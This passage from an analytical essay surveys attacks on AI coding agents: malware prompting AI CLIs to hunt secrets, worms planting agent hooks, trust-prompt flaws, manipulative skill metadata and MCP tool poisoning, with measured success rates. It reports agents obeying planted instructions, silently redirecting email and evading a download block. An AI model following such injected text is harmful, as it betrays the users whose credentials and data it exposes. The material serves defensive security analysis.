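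The malicious packages stayed on npm for four hours. Each contained a script that ran after installation, searched the computer for sensitive data and uploaded what it found to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with approval requests turned off and told it in writing to list files that might be worth stealing.

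*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, measures how well this worked. Over 1,700 users had secrets exposed, and Wiz collected data on more than a thousand of these cases. About half of the victims had at least one of the AI tools installed, but many of the tools lacked credit, valid credentials or a working configuration. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because its default settings kept it inside the project's folder. In many other cases, the AI tool searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

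The attackers changed their request at least twice during those four hours. One version described the task as an authorised security test, presumably to make it sound legitimate, but Wiz found that this wording led to refusals.

The Nx attack would have been nearly as bad without the AI tools, which helped steal data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz counted over 20,000 files taken with the tools' help, containing fewer than 100 different working secrets. The attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000 verified secrets, most of which the ordinary part of the script had collected directly. The attackers also used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public.

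Wiz suggests that attackers use written requests because they are flexible and may escape detection. A scanner can look for code that searches a disk for passwords, but this malware contained a paragraph of English asking the agent to do the search, and the agent worked out how. The drawback for the attacker is that the results are less consistent.

Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, written for Socket, which sells package scanning, describe the Nx attack as one of the first documented supply-chain attacks to abuse AI command-line tools. *The s1ngularity attack*, from Okta, which sells login and identity products, reports a more conservative reading, in which the attack is a further development of "living off the land", an established term for attacks that misuse trusted programs already on the victim's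 machine. The term fits well because the malware already ran with the user's access and didn't need an agent to gain entry.

The comparison is incomplete, because an ordinary system program carries out the same command every time and cannot refuse it. An agent can refuse, misunderstand or search the wrong folder, and in this attack it did all three. The request also reached the agent as though the user had typed it, so a model trained to distrust instructions in files and web pages could have recognized it as an outsider's only from its content.

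In February 2026, attackers tried the method again by compromising the Visual Studio Code extension for Trivy, a security scanner, on the OpenVSX marketplace. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes code in version 1.8.12 that used a local AI coding agent to collect sensitive information and send it out. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) adds that the attackers refined the code in version 1.8.13, and that it was meant to publish the results in a GitHub repository, as in the Nx attack. The list of tools had grown to five, according to VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack*, and both versions were removed from the marketplace on 28 February. None of these sources gives a number of victims or a success rate, so it is unclear whether the attackers had solved the problems that weakened the Nx version.

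### Worms that use agent settings

Package malware now uses session hooks too. Shai-Hulud, a worm that copies itself from one victim to others, has spread through npm in several waves since September 2025. According to Snyk's chronology, the wave of 29 April 2026 was the first to persist on a machine through the settings of an AI coding agent. By the time Guo and colleagues published their paper in June, project-init's method was therefore no longer limited to skills.

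Tenable, another security vendor, notes that developers use session hooks legitimately to prepare their environment or check the versions of their tools. The worm searches the user's home folder for agent settings files and adds its own command to them. *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, from the vendor Sonar, reports that the hook runs when another developer downloads an infected repository and opens it in Claude Code. The hook starts a program that searches more than 80 environment variables and 130 file locations for credentials without displaying anything in the terminal.

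By June 2026, a later version called Hades was spreading through the configuration files themselves. Fogel (2026), writing for the security company Pillar in *Your agents answer to Hades*, reports that Hades used a stolen GitHub token to add these files to every repository the victim could change, and that it reached 73 Microsoft repositories. The files target Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and Visual Studio Code. The theft can begin when a developer opens an infected project, even if they don't install any packages.

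These attacks are serious, and they exist because developers now use agents. They support the view that project configuration files deserve as much care as code. But they rely mostly on hooks, which run without the model deciding anything, so they are weak evidence for the narrower claim that text and code combine into a new kind of attack.

### Comparison with code-only compromise

The table compares an attack through code alone with one that also uses an agent or its instructions.

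| | Code-only compromise | Attack that uses an agent or its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Installation, import or launch of a program | A matching request, an opened project or a new session |
| Interpreter | The computer | A model, often followed by the computer |
| Authority used | The access of the account that runs the program | The same access, plus services and approvals that the agent already has |
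| Repeatability | Usually the same result on similar machines | Varies with the model, the wording and the task |
| Traces left | Files, processes and network connections | The same if code runs, otherwise perhaps only a changed answer |
| Persistence | Startup files and scheduled tasks | Session hooks and standing instructions |
| Removal | Delete the program and undo its changes | Also clean agent settings and instruction files in each project |

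The difference in triggers is mostly superficial. Macros, small programs inside office documents, can run when someone opens the document, and build files run commands when someone compiles a project. Agent products also vary in whether they ask the user first. Fogel reports that several of the Hades hooks start without asking, but AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that let its coding tools run commands from a project's configuration files only after the user had agreed to trust the project. Office programs have long asked a similar question about macros.

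The two columns differ in authority only in some attacks. In the Nx case, the AI tools ran under the same account as the malware, so they could reach only what the malware could already reach. But if an agent is connected to the user's email or a company database, instructions can make it use that connection without any malicious program on the machine.

Once it runs, a combined attack seems to give a monitor nearly as much evidence as an attack through code alone. In tests by Guo and colleagues, successful code attacks left a median of seven signs of malicious activity in the system's records, and combined attacks left six. Only attacks made purely through instructions left none. A combined attack may still be harder to recognise before it runs.

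Persistence and removal differ less than they appear to in the table. Hive Security, a small security blog, warns that deleting an infected package does not remove the hooks it has written into a project. Uninstalling a package was not always enough before agents either. Strumpflohner told Nx victims to check their terminal's startup files for an added shutdown command, clear their package caches and replace their access tokens. However, a standing instruction in prose is harder to clean up than a hook, since it may contain no command or address to search for and can look like a colleague's note about how the project works.

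The remaining element is the interpreter. Its closest precedent is the person who reads a phishing email and may comply, hesitate or report it. With an agent, the software itself reads the instruction, and its response is similarly uncertain. A user may never see the instruction, and the agent can follow it in seconds on every machine where the skill is installed.

The uncertainty also changes how these attacks fail. The syntax error in the Amazon Q extension stopped the malicious code for everyone who installed that version, but the refusals in the Nx attack stopped it for only some victims, and changing a few words altered the proportion. If a reviewer runs a skill once and sees nothing wrong, the model may have ignored the harmful sentence on that run. Another model, or another user's request, could produce a different result from the same files.

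## The case that the weakness is the authority given to the agent

The altered PowerPoint skill uploaded a user's slides from Claude Code, but the same script failed on Claude's website, which blocked most outgoing traffic. The only difference was what the agent was able to do. People who attribute the danger to the agent's authority argue from cases like this one because they expect hostile text to reach an agent sooner or later.

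### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the problem with an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in a protected directory so that it could record statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name entered it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

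Hardy found no mistake in the code that wrote the output. It had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file. Checking file names would not have solved this, since the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate.

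Tymshare first let programs switch between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing records could not supply a capability for them.

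A coding agent normally runs under the developer's account. It can read source code and private keys, change files and reach the network, and it may also have access tokens for GitHub or a company database. If a skill includes an instruction to upload a file, the skill's author chooses the file, but the agent uploads it with the developer's permissions. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from a company that sells code scanning, applies Hardy's analysis to agents in this way and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

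The comparison is imperfect because the attacker at Tymshare was the person running the compiler, whereas the person running an agent is usually the victim, and the attacker is someone whose text the agent reads. The compiler also received the file name separately from its instructions, so its programmers at least knew which value came from the customer.

Hardy distinguishes the confused deputy from the Trojan horse, a hostile program that gains the user's authority because the user runs it. Skills can involve either. An agent that follows an instruction to email a private file to a stranger is a confused deputy. If it starts a script that steals the file, the script is a Trojan horse. Most of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected delivered a Trojan horse, so the idea of a confused deputy explains only how the program came to run.

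### Why the agent cannot keep its sources apart

An agent could avoid much of this confusion if it reliably tracked who wrote each instruction. Products label the vendor's text, the user's messages and the results of commands, and developers train models to weight them differently. But the labels are part of the same text as the content they describe, and a model has no equivalent of the separate channel that protects a database. The weighting is also a learned tendency that can fail.

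A developer also cannot simply forbid the agent to follow instructions in outside text, because users often want it to. Someone who asks an agent to set up a project as its README describes is asking it to follow a stranger's instructions. A skill consists mostly of such instructions, and the user installs it so that the agent will follow them.

Li and colleagues argue that the format gives skills operator-level authority, the same authority as standing instructions from the company that runs the agent, which a user's later messages are not supposed to override. The argument is convincing for a skill's name and description, because the agent program copies them into the system prompt. It is less clear that it holds for the rest of SKILL.md, which the agent usually opens with a file-reading command, like any other document. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models differ in how they resolve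 conflicts between a skill and the user's request.

They write A for the set of actions available to an agent and Dᵢ for the actions that skill i declares. The format doesn't confine the skill to Dᵢ, so its text can direct the agent to take any action in A. A \ Dᵢ is the set of undeclared actions the skill could have the agent take. For the expense-report skill, Dᵢ might include reading a form and adding up totals. If the agent runs under the user's account, A \ Dᵢ could include reading the user's private keys and sending them to a server.

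A skill has an optional field where its author can list the tools it may use, but the format does not require products to enforce the list. Claude Code checks this list when authorising tool use, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read it. The same list can therefore give a skill different authority in different products.

### One approval for many actions

The consent gap is the mismatch between what a user approves and what a skill can then do. When someone installs a skill, they approve its description and whatever else they have read. According to Li and colleagues, that approval then applies in every later session, covers every action the skill may direct, and remains in force when the skill changes. If an attacker takes over a harmless skill and rewrites its instructions, the approval users gave to the old instructions also applies to the new ones.

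*From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025) describes a test by a researcher at Cato Networks, a company that sells network security. The researcher made a small change to the GIF Creator skill that Anthropic publishes. Claude Code asked for approval once, displaying code that looked harmless but was only part of what would run. After approval, the altered skill ran MedusaLocker, a real ransomware program, and encrypted the files in a controlled test environment without another request for permission.

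Cherny reported this to Anthropic on 30 October 2025. Anthropic replied that skills are intended to execute code, that it warns users before a skill runs, and that "it is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills". Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave Axios the same answer.

Anthropic has a point, because an ordinary installer also asks for permission once and can then encrypt every file the user can change. The demonstration shows what a malicious skill can do, but not that anyone has suffered such an attack. Cherny's warning of a multimillion-dollar incident is based on an average cost of ransomware attacks in general.

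The stronger part of the complaint concerns what the approval prompts lead people to believe. Claude Code asks about individual commands as it works, so a user can reasonably expect it to ask about anything important, which they wouldn't expect of an ordinary installer. In the demonstration, even in the strictest mode, the approval requests covered only the visible code.

### Repository files and the trust prompt

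A project configuration file comes with the code, so it can reach an agent without anyone choosing to install it. This route is older than skills. In March 2025, Pillar Security showed that attackers could make Cursor and GitHub Copilot write malicious code by hiding instructions in rules files, which contain standing guidance for coding assistants. Those attacks needed a model to follow the hidden instructions, whereas the agent program itself acts on settings files.

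Claude Code reads settings from a file inside the repository so that everyone on a team gets the same configuration. Anyone who can add a file to the repository can therefore change how the agent starts on a colleague's machine. The main protection is a trust prompt, which asks the user whether to trust a new folder's contents when Claude Code opens it. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in this arrangement that researchers at the security company Check Point reported to Anthropic between July and October 2025.

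The first concerned hooks. The researchers wrote one that opened the calculator when a session began. When they started Claude Code and agreed to trust the folder, the calculator opened at once. They had expected another question first, because the prompt referred to executing files "with your permission" and Claude Code asked separately before running ordinary commands. Anthropic completed its fix, a clearer warning, on 26 August 2025. Anthropic accepts in its advisory, as kept in the database of the code-hosting company GitLab, that the old wording did not properly explain what agreement would allow.

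The next flaw let a repository run commands before the user had agreed to anything. A repository can list MCP servers for Claude Code to start, each with a command. Claude Code was supposed to ask the user first, but the repository's own settings could approve the servers in advance. In the researchers' test, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before the user had answered it. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code start the servers only after the user agrees. The public record, *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), lists version 1.0.111 as fixed.

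Another setting determined which server received Claude Code's requests to the model. A repository could substitute an attacker's server, and Claude Code contacted it before the user had answered the trust prompt. Each request contained the user's API key, a secret that gives access to a paid account. With the key, an attacker could run up charges and read or delete files that colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. The workspace blocked direct downloads of these files, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to make a copy.

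Anthropic fixed the key leak on 28 December 2025. NIST's *CVE-2026-21852*, in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that the leak affected versions before 2.0.65. An assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852*, dated 21 January 2026, records no exploitation. Check Point's account reports no harm from any of the three flaws before Anthropic fixed them.

Researchers found more ways around the prompt in the following months. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reported that Claude Code read its permission mode from the repository's settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt, so a repository could choose a mode that prevented the prompt from appearing. A month later, OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) reported a flaw in how Claude Code recognised folders the user had already trusted, which a repository could exploit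 by imitating a trusted folder.

| Identifier | Published | What a repository could do | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | 29 August 2025 | Run hooks without a specific warning | After the user agreed |
| CVE-2025-59536 | 3 October 2025 | Start its own MCP servers | Before the user agreed |
| CVE-2026-21852 | 21 January 2026 | Send the user's API key to an attacker | Before the user agreed |
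| CVE-2026-33068 | 19 March 2026 | Select a mode that skipped the prompt | Without the prompt |
| CVE-2026-40068 | 24 April 2026 | Pass itself off as a trusted folder | Without the prompt |

The underlying problem in all five is that Claude Code either used information from the repository while still deciding whether to trust it, or prompted the user to trust it without explaining what that included. The first is a programming error that a vendor can correct. The second involves a judgement about what the user has agreed to, on which the researchers and Anthropic disagree.

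### What the user agrees to

*TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI on 7 May 2026, describes how, as soon as a user trusted a repository's folder, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI could all start MCP servers that the repository defined. Such a server runs as an ordinary program with the user's full access, including to files outside the project. All four products preselected the option to trust the folder, so the user only had to press Enter.

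The products differed in what they disclosed. Gemini CLI named each MCP server it was about to start, Cursor CLI warned about MCP servers without listing them, and the other two asked only whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code's earlier prompt warned that the project's MCP file could execute code and offered to open the project with the servers turned off. Adversa reports that version 2.1 replaced this with a general question about trust. A warning is a fragile fix because a later redesign can remove it without changing the code it warned about.

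Anthropic declined to treat Adversa's finding as a vulnerability. It regards agreement to trust a folder as consent to the project's whole configuration, including a server that starts afterwards. Adversa accepts that Anthropic may define consent this way, but doubts that users know they are agreeing to this much. It also points out that Claude Code shows a second warning, with refusal as the default, if a project tries to turn off permission checks for the agent's built-in tools, but not if a project starts an outside program. Anthropic replies that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the second warning is an additional layer of defence.

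Adversa's argument seems stronger about consent than about security in general. A person who would have refused if shown a list of the commands has not meaningfully agreed to run them. But many people would press Enter anyway, and Adversa did not measure how many would read a better prompt.

The argument from consent fails when nobody is present to consent. Many projects use continuous integration, in which a server automatically builds and tests proposed changes. Claude Code shows no trust prompt when it runs there. In Adversa's test on its own repository, a proposed configuration was enough to send the server's secrets to the researchers. An outsider who can get a project to run the agent on a proposed change may therefore obtain credentials that no user has agreed to expose.

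### Old plumbing in new agents

Some of the later disclosures have little to do with language models. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) summarises work by Manifold Security, which found eight flaws in seven command-line agents. Each agent used Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, to find out which project it was in. Git's settings can name a command to run during such checks, and the agents ran it outside their usual restrictions. In Claude Code and one other agent, this happened before the user had accepted the trust prompt. Manifold wrote that the vulnerability was "not in the model, or in anything new".

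This kind of attack also depends on how the victim gets the project. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) explains that copying a repository from GitLab in the normal way does not transfer its local Git settings. The victim would have to receive the project another way, such as in a zip file or through a shared folder.

GitLab's researchers found that DeepSeek-Reasonix, a program for working with coding agents, had blocked four ways to run commands through Git but missed another, even though a comment in the program's code mentioned the gap. GitLab observes that each agent tends to block only the route that caused its last incident. Hardy made a similar complaint about Tymshare, where the rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators, and each new exception risked making some other program insecure.

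Real attackers have combined old and new triggers. On 3 June 2026, a worm called Miasma spread through configuration files much as Hades did. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, by another security company, SafeDep, counts more than 120 affected repositories. SafeDep found that five repositories belonging to one developer had received the same malicious change within 49 seconds. The change contained one harmful program and five ways to start it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI would start it through a hook, and Visual Studio Code through a task that ran when someone opened the folder. Running the project's tests would also start it. Only the method for Cursor depended on a model, because it was a written rule telling the agent to run the program.

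### The objection from usefulness

This evidence supports the objection that agents have inherited a general weakness of personal computers, which give programs the user's full authority. An npm package can run a script during installation with the same access to private keys that a coding agent has. Editors run tasks when people open folders, so the Miasma worm can run without any agent if a developer opens its files in Visual Studio Code. GitLab notes that plain Git programs already have security advisories for the same kind of settings.

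Authority is also the reason people use agents. An agent that cannot read a project, change its files or run its tests is of little help to a programmer. ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier design that OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024, shows the drawback of restricting authority. Each plugin could use only the operations it had declared, and its code ran on the provider's servers. Li and colleagues rate this design as safer than skills on every security property that the format itself determines. But they report that few people adopted plugins, partly because developers needed programming knowledge and could not describe long procedures.

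The objection is right about most of the configuration flaws. A hook that runs before a trust prompt is a fault in the program that contains the model, and it would be just as serious in an ordinary editor. These flaws, like the worms that use session hooks, provide little evidence about whether a model can be trusted with authority.

The view still explains attacks in which the victim runs no hostile program at first. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the security company Forever found a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. The file looked like a long set of engineering guidelines and contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious npm package. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but a website can save a text file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval.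 An operating system would require confirmation before running a downloaded program, but not for a text file, which was harmless until people began opening agents in that folder.

Forever then tested a similar file written for Claude Code. The file contained instructions to save a settings change that would send the agent's requests, and the user's login token, to an attacker's server. The attack resembles the key leak that Anthropic had fixed the previous December, except that here the model made the change, which it did in about half of the tests. Fixing how a program loads its settings does not prevent this if the agent has the authority to edit them and can be persuaded to do so.

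The practical lesson is to give an agent only the authority its task requires. Hardy's capabilities could help do this, but they would not prevent every attack. An agent using the altered PowerPoint skill needs access to one presentation and no network connection. If that is all it has, the "backup" fails whatever instructions the skill contains, and the user loses nothing by the restriction. An email assistant is harder to protect because it has to read private messages and send new ones, and an attacker needs no more authority than that to make it forward those messages to a stranger. Hardy's compiler would have used each capability for the purpose its programmers had fixed, whereas a model decides how to use its capabilities by reading its context, part of which the attacker may have written.

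## Do names and descriptions make an attack reach further?

If malicious skills are ordinary malware, their names and descriptions may help persuade someone to install a skill, but the program inside does the damage. People who think hybrid artifacts are different expect this metadata to matter more, because software now reads it and acts on it before any code runs.

A registry's search engine uses metadata to decide which skills to list, and an agent uses it to choose among them. A human or model reviewer then compares a skill's behaviour with its stated purpose, so whoever writes the description also influences what the reviewer finds suspicious.

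Registry search often uses an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The registry converts the user's query and each skill's text this way, then ranks the skills by how similar their lists are to the query's, measured by cosine similarity. An author can therefore raise a skill's rank by changing its text, even if the skill works no better.

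### Separate tests of search, selection and review

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested these three uses separately in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*. They took 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompts), and changed only the text of each skill's SKILL.md.

The search test added 20 tokens to each skill file, about 1% of its average length. A program chose the words by trying many candidates and keeping those that most increased the file's similarity to a query such as "travel". With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model, the altered skill outscored its original in 86% of cases, and its score rose by an average of 16.4%. The added words are a jumble, so a person who opened the file would probably notice them.

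When each altered skill competed with the top 20 in its category, 80% reached the top ten and 56% reached the top three. Chance would put about half in the top ten and about 15% in the top three, so 56% is a large improvement and 80% is a more modest one. But when the program chose words using a different embedding model, only 14% to 18% reached the top three when OpenAI's model ranked them. An attacker therefore gains much more by testing against the model that the registry uses.

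ClawHub also takes popularity into account. Saha and colleagues approximated its ranking of a skill s for a query q as:

S(s, q) = S_lex(s, q) + S_vec(s, q) + 0.08 log(1 + downloads)

S_lex is higher when words match, and S_vec is higher when meanings are similar. Altered skills with 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 skills, won 74% of their comparisons. In a test based on the 50 newest skills, altered versions with no downloads won 94% of the time at launch but 40% an hour later, presumably because the competing skills had begun to get downloads.

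The formula may explain why. If the logarithm is natural, 579 downloads add about 0.51 to the score. If S_vec is plain cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1, a 16.4% rise adds less than 0.15. Under these assumptions, wording would matter most between skills of similar popularity.

To test whether a description affects which skill an agent chooses, the researchers added one sentence to a skill's description, claiming that the skill was the best available, actively maintained or secure, or that agents should choose it. An agent called Hermes chose between the original and altered versions for a suitable task. Across 2,000 trials with each of four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B), it chose the altered version 77.6% of the time on average. The two versions did the same work, so an agent unaffected by the added sentence would have chosen each about half the time.

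The added sentence may not explain all of this preference. Saha and colleagues write that they changed only the description, but in their printed examples the altered skill also has a new name ending in "-pro", such as travel-manager-pro. They don't describe a control that changed only the name. An agent that prefers "pro" versions is still easy to manipulate, but the added sentence alone could have produced a figure lower than 77.6%.

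For the review test, the researchers built a local copy of a ClawHub-style vetting process, which combined fixed rules, a model acting as reviewer and a VirusTotal scan. They started with 47 skills that passed every check and made 94 versions containing a direct malicious instruction. The process flagged all 94 but classed only 68.2% as malicious. If a policy blocked only skills classed as malicious, the rest would have stayed available with a warning. When the researchers changed how the file presented the malicious instructions, between 36.5% and 100% of versions avoided being classed as malicious, depending on the technique. Most of these changes were in the body of SKILL.md, so the test shows that wording affects review but provides little evidence about names and descriptions.

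### One description through search and selection

An attacker needs the same skill to rank well in search and then be chosen by the agent, but text that helps with the first may not help with the second. *MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the two stages together, counting an attack as successful only if a skill reached the top five search results and the agent then chose it.

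The study sampled 1,540 skills from four collections (ClawHub, SkillRet, SkillCenter and SRA-Bench) that together contain 102,368 skills. It changed only each skill's name and description. A model drafted the new text, tested it against four rival skills with the same capability, and revised it after studying the requests that went to rivals. This took about 33 model calls per skill. The final test used 7,690 requests that had not been used in the drafting.

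Two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, both running GPT-5.4, chose the attacker's skill for 74.2% of requests on average. The best of five competing methods, an adaptation of *Skill-Inject*, reached 38.7%. The same metadata worked on agents running four other models, with success rates from 60.0% to 86.1%, although the researchers had not rewritten it for those models.

Several of the competing methods were designed to cause harm after an agent had loaded a skill, so it is unsurprising that they were worse at getting chosen. The fairest comparison is with Semantic+, which succeeded for 37.2% of requests. Wen and colleagues built it from Saha and colleagues' search and selection attacks.

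Wen and colleagues also tried four defences, two that reordered the search results and two that scanned the skills for malicious content. The attack's average success rate fell to between 54.7% and 67.5%, depending on the defence. The altered skills had no harmful payload for the scanners to find, so these rates do not mean that the scanners missed malware in most cases. Some of the competing attacks did add harmful instructions or scripts, which gave the scanners more to detect.

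Other conditions favoured the attacker too. Wen and colleagues allowed 1,290 characters for the name and description together, about 200 more than the public specification permits, so a strict registry might reject some of the metadata. The search did not take popularity into account. The test requests came from the skills' own contents, and there is no result for the unaltered skills, so it is unclear how often the agents would have chosen those skills anyway.

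### The chain as a product

The stages can be written as a product, in which each probability assumes that the attack has passed the stage before:

P(harm) = P(found) × P(selected) × P(followed) × P(not stopped)

For a single request, P(found) is the chance that the skill appears in the search results, and P(selected) is the chance that the agent then chooses it. P(followed) is the chance that the agent carries out the harmful instruction or runs the harmful code. P(not stopped) is the chance that no permission check, sandbox or person prevents the damage.

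The first two values in this table come from MetaCascade's results. Its skills reached the top five for 92.8% of requests, and the agent chose them for 74.2% of all requests, so it chose them 80.0% of the time when it saw them (0.742 / 0.928). The last two values are invented, because Wen and colleagues ran no harmful payload.

| Stage | Semantic+ | MetaCascade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(found) | 0.901 | 0.928 | Measured |
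| P(selected) | 0.412 | 0.800 | Calculated from measured rates |
| P(followed) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Invented |
| P(not stopped) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Invented |
| P(harm) | 0.093 | 0.186 | Product |

For 10,000 matching requests, the same payload would cause harm about 930 times with the Semantic+ text and 1,860 times with MetaCascade's. Almost all of the difference comes from the agent's choice, since both methods did well in search. The two-to-one ratio does not depend on the invented values, because they are the same in both columns and cancel out.

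Semantic+ also changes text outside the description, so comparing MetaCascade before and after its repeated revisions better isolates the effect of the metadata. Its success rates on the four collections were between 46% and 52% before the revisions and between 77% and 81% after seven rounds, more than the main test used. Improving only the names and descriptions therefore let the attack reach roughly 1.6 times as many requests.

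The later probabilities may change in practice. A description that promises to share files could make an upload look normal to the agent and the user, which would raise P(followed) and P(not stopped). An extravagant description could also make a reviewer suspicious and have the opposite effect.

How much an attacker gains from a better description depends on how often the skill is already chosen. A skill already chosen for 74% of requests can increase its reach by at most about a third, while an obscure skill that goes from 1% to 50% (both invented figures) would reach fifty times as many victims. If the sandbox always stops the payload, a better description doesn't help the attacker at all.

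Metadata therefore extends the reach of whatever the skill contains, including the credential stealers that attackers used before agents existed. All of these results are consistent with the view that malicious skills are ordinary malware and their metadata is effective advertising.

### Descriptions that work without a call

Advertising is a poor description of tool poisoning in MCP servers. When a user connects a server, the agent program normally puts the descriptions of its tools into the model's context, where they can affect what the model does with other tools. The attacker still needs someone to connect the server but no longer needs the agent to choose the malicious tool. The product becomes:

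P(harm) = P(connected) × P(followed) × P(not stopped)

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the attack. Invariant, which sells security tools for agents, connected the Cursor coding agent to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description gave a false technical reason for sending all email to the attacker's address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, it sent the message there instead, without mentioning the change. The log of tool calls would list only the trusted email tool.

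Invariant's experiment showed that the attack was possible, but did not measure how often it worked. *MCPTox* (2025), a set of tests based on 45 real MCP servers, found an average success rate of 36.5%. It also found that text written for tool outputs was less effective in a tool description. Its explanation is that an output is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many that have been there from the start. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write the descriptions and found that these misdirected older models more often than handwritten descriptions did, still without any call to the poisoned tool.

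*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) has the best measurement for more recent models, from tests in July 2026 that ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models. The tests used 11 frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and one direct connection to the models. Each agent had access to a folder containing a planted secret, a malicious server, and a legitimate server with file and web tools. A separate test server recorded any data that the agent sent to the attacker's address.

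Of the 9,215 runs that produced a result, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The scenarios came from published techniques, so some models may have done well partly because their training included similar attacks.

The 22.9% success rate covers outcomes of very different severity. In 255 runs, or 2.8%, the test server received the secret. In another 487, it received a request without the secret. Most of the remaining successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which the researchers had built to record the call without forwarding anything. As an estimate of theft, 22.9% is too high, but 2.8% is probably too low because a real attacker would have received whatever those calls contained.

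Only the legitimate server's web tools could reach the test server, so in the 742 runs (8.1% of the total) where the test server received something, the agent had used a trusted tool for the attacker. These runs are the closest match to Invariant's email experiment, though not an exact one, because some scenarios put the hostile text in a tool's output instead of its description.

None of the frameworks checked what a tool description contained before passing it to the model. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain, which makes the most widely downloaded framework in the study, replied that its library was supposed to pass the information on unchanged. Microsoft replied that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted, so an attacker who controls one has already crossed the boundary that matters. That argument is familiar from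 ordinary software, but it is less convincing when a user connected a server only to add numbers and the server can now influence where the user's email goes.

### Lookalike names and inflated download counts

Attackers have long used false signals to make packages look trustworthy, and they do the same with skills. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 skills that imitated legitimate tools and came with convincing documentation. Unit 42, a security vendor's research group, reports that one account published two malicious skills on ClawHub in May 2026 for users of TradingView, a financial charting service, and that the registry had labelled one of them "Pass".

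Attackers are also known to target download counts. *Hijacking trust*, by the security vendor Silverfort, describes a flaw in ClawHub that let the company's researchers move a skill to first place in the rankings. VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill* explains that the registry had left the function that increases download counts open to the public. Under Saha and colleagues' formula, 10,000 false downloads would add about 0.74 to a skill's score, far more than the words Saha and colleagues added. An attacker who could exploit such a flaw would have little need to optimise the skill's text.

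Some old defences still work too. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, attacks on one framework, Pydantic AI, succeeded only 16.6% of the time, mainly because it refused to register two tools with the same name. This rule blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server had copied a legitimate tool's name, without any need to judge what the descriptions meant.

Unlike typosquatting, an attack that rewrites descriptions does not depend on a person misreading a name or a model inventing one. MetaCascade's skills were chosen because their descriptions seemed to suit the request. An attacker can also test a description privately with a few dozen calls to a model, and the result can work on other models too. So far, this has been shown only in the laboratory. Wen and colleagues published none of their altered skills, and the attackers in the campaigns above relied on borrowed names and plausible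 documentation.

The clearest difference from older registries is that a tool's description can do harm even if nobody uses the tool. While the description of an unused npm package is only text on a web page, the description of an unused tool stays in the agent's context and can cause the agent to redirect an email. Skills may have the same weakness, since their descriptions also stay in the context, and the skill format doesn't require a version field, which would help users notice a change. Neither Saha and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues tested whether a skill's description can misdirect an agent that never loads the skill.

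## Can the model's own output become or spread the payload?

In the attacks described so far, an attacker usually wrote the harmful code or text and waited for an agent to run or read it. But agents also write scripts, copy examples, recommend packages and save files, and the harmful part of an attack may first appear in that output. Someone who inspects the skill beforehand may then find no harmful program in it.

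### Code that the agent writes itself

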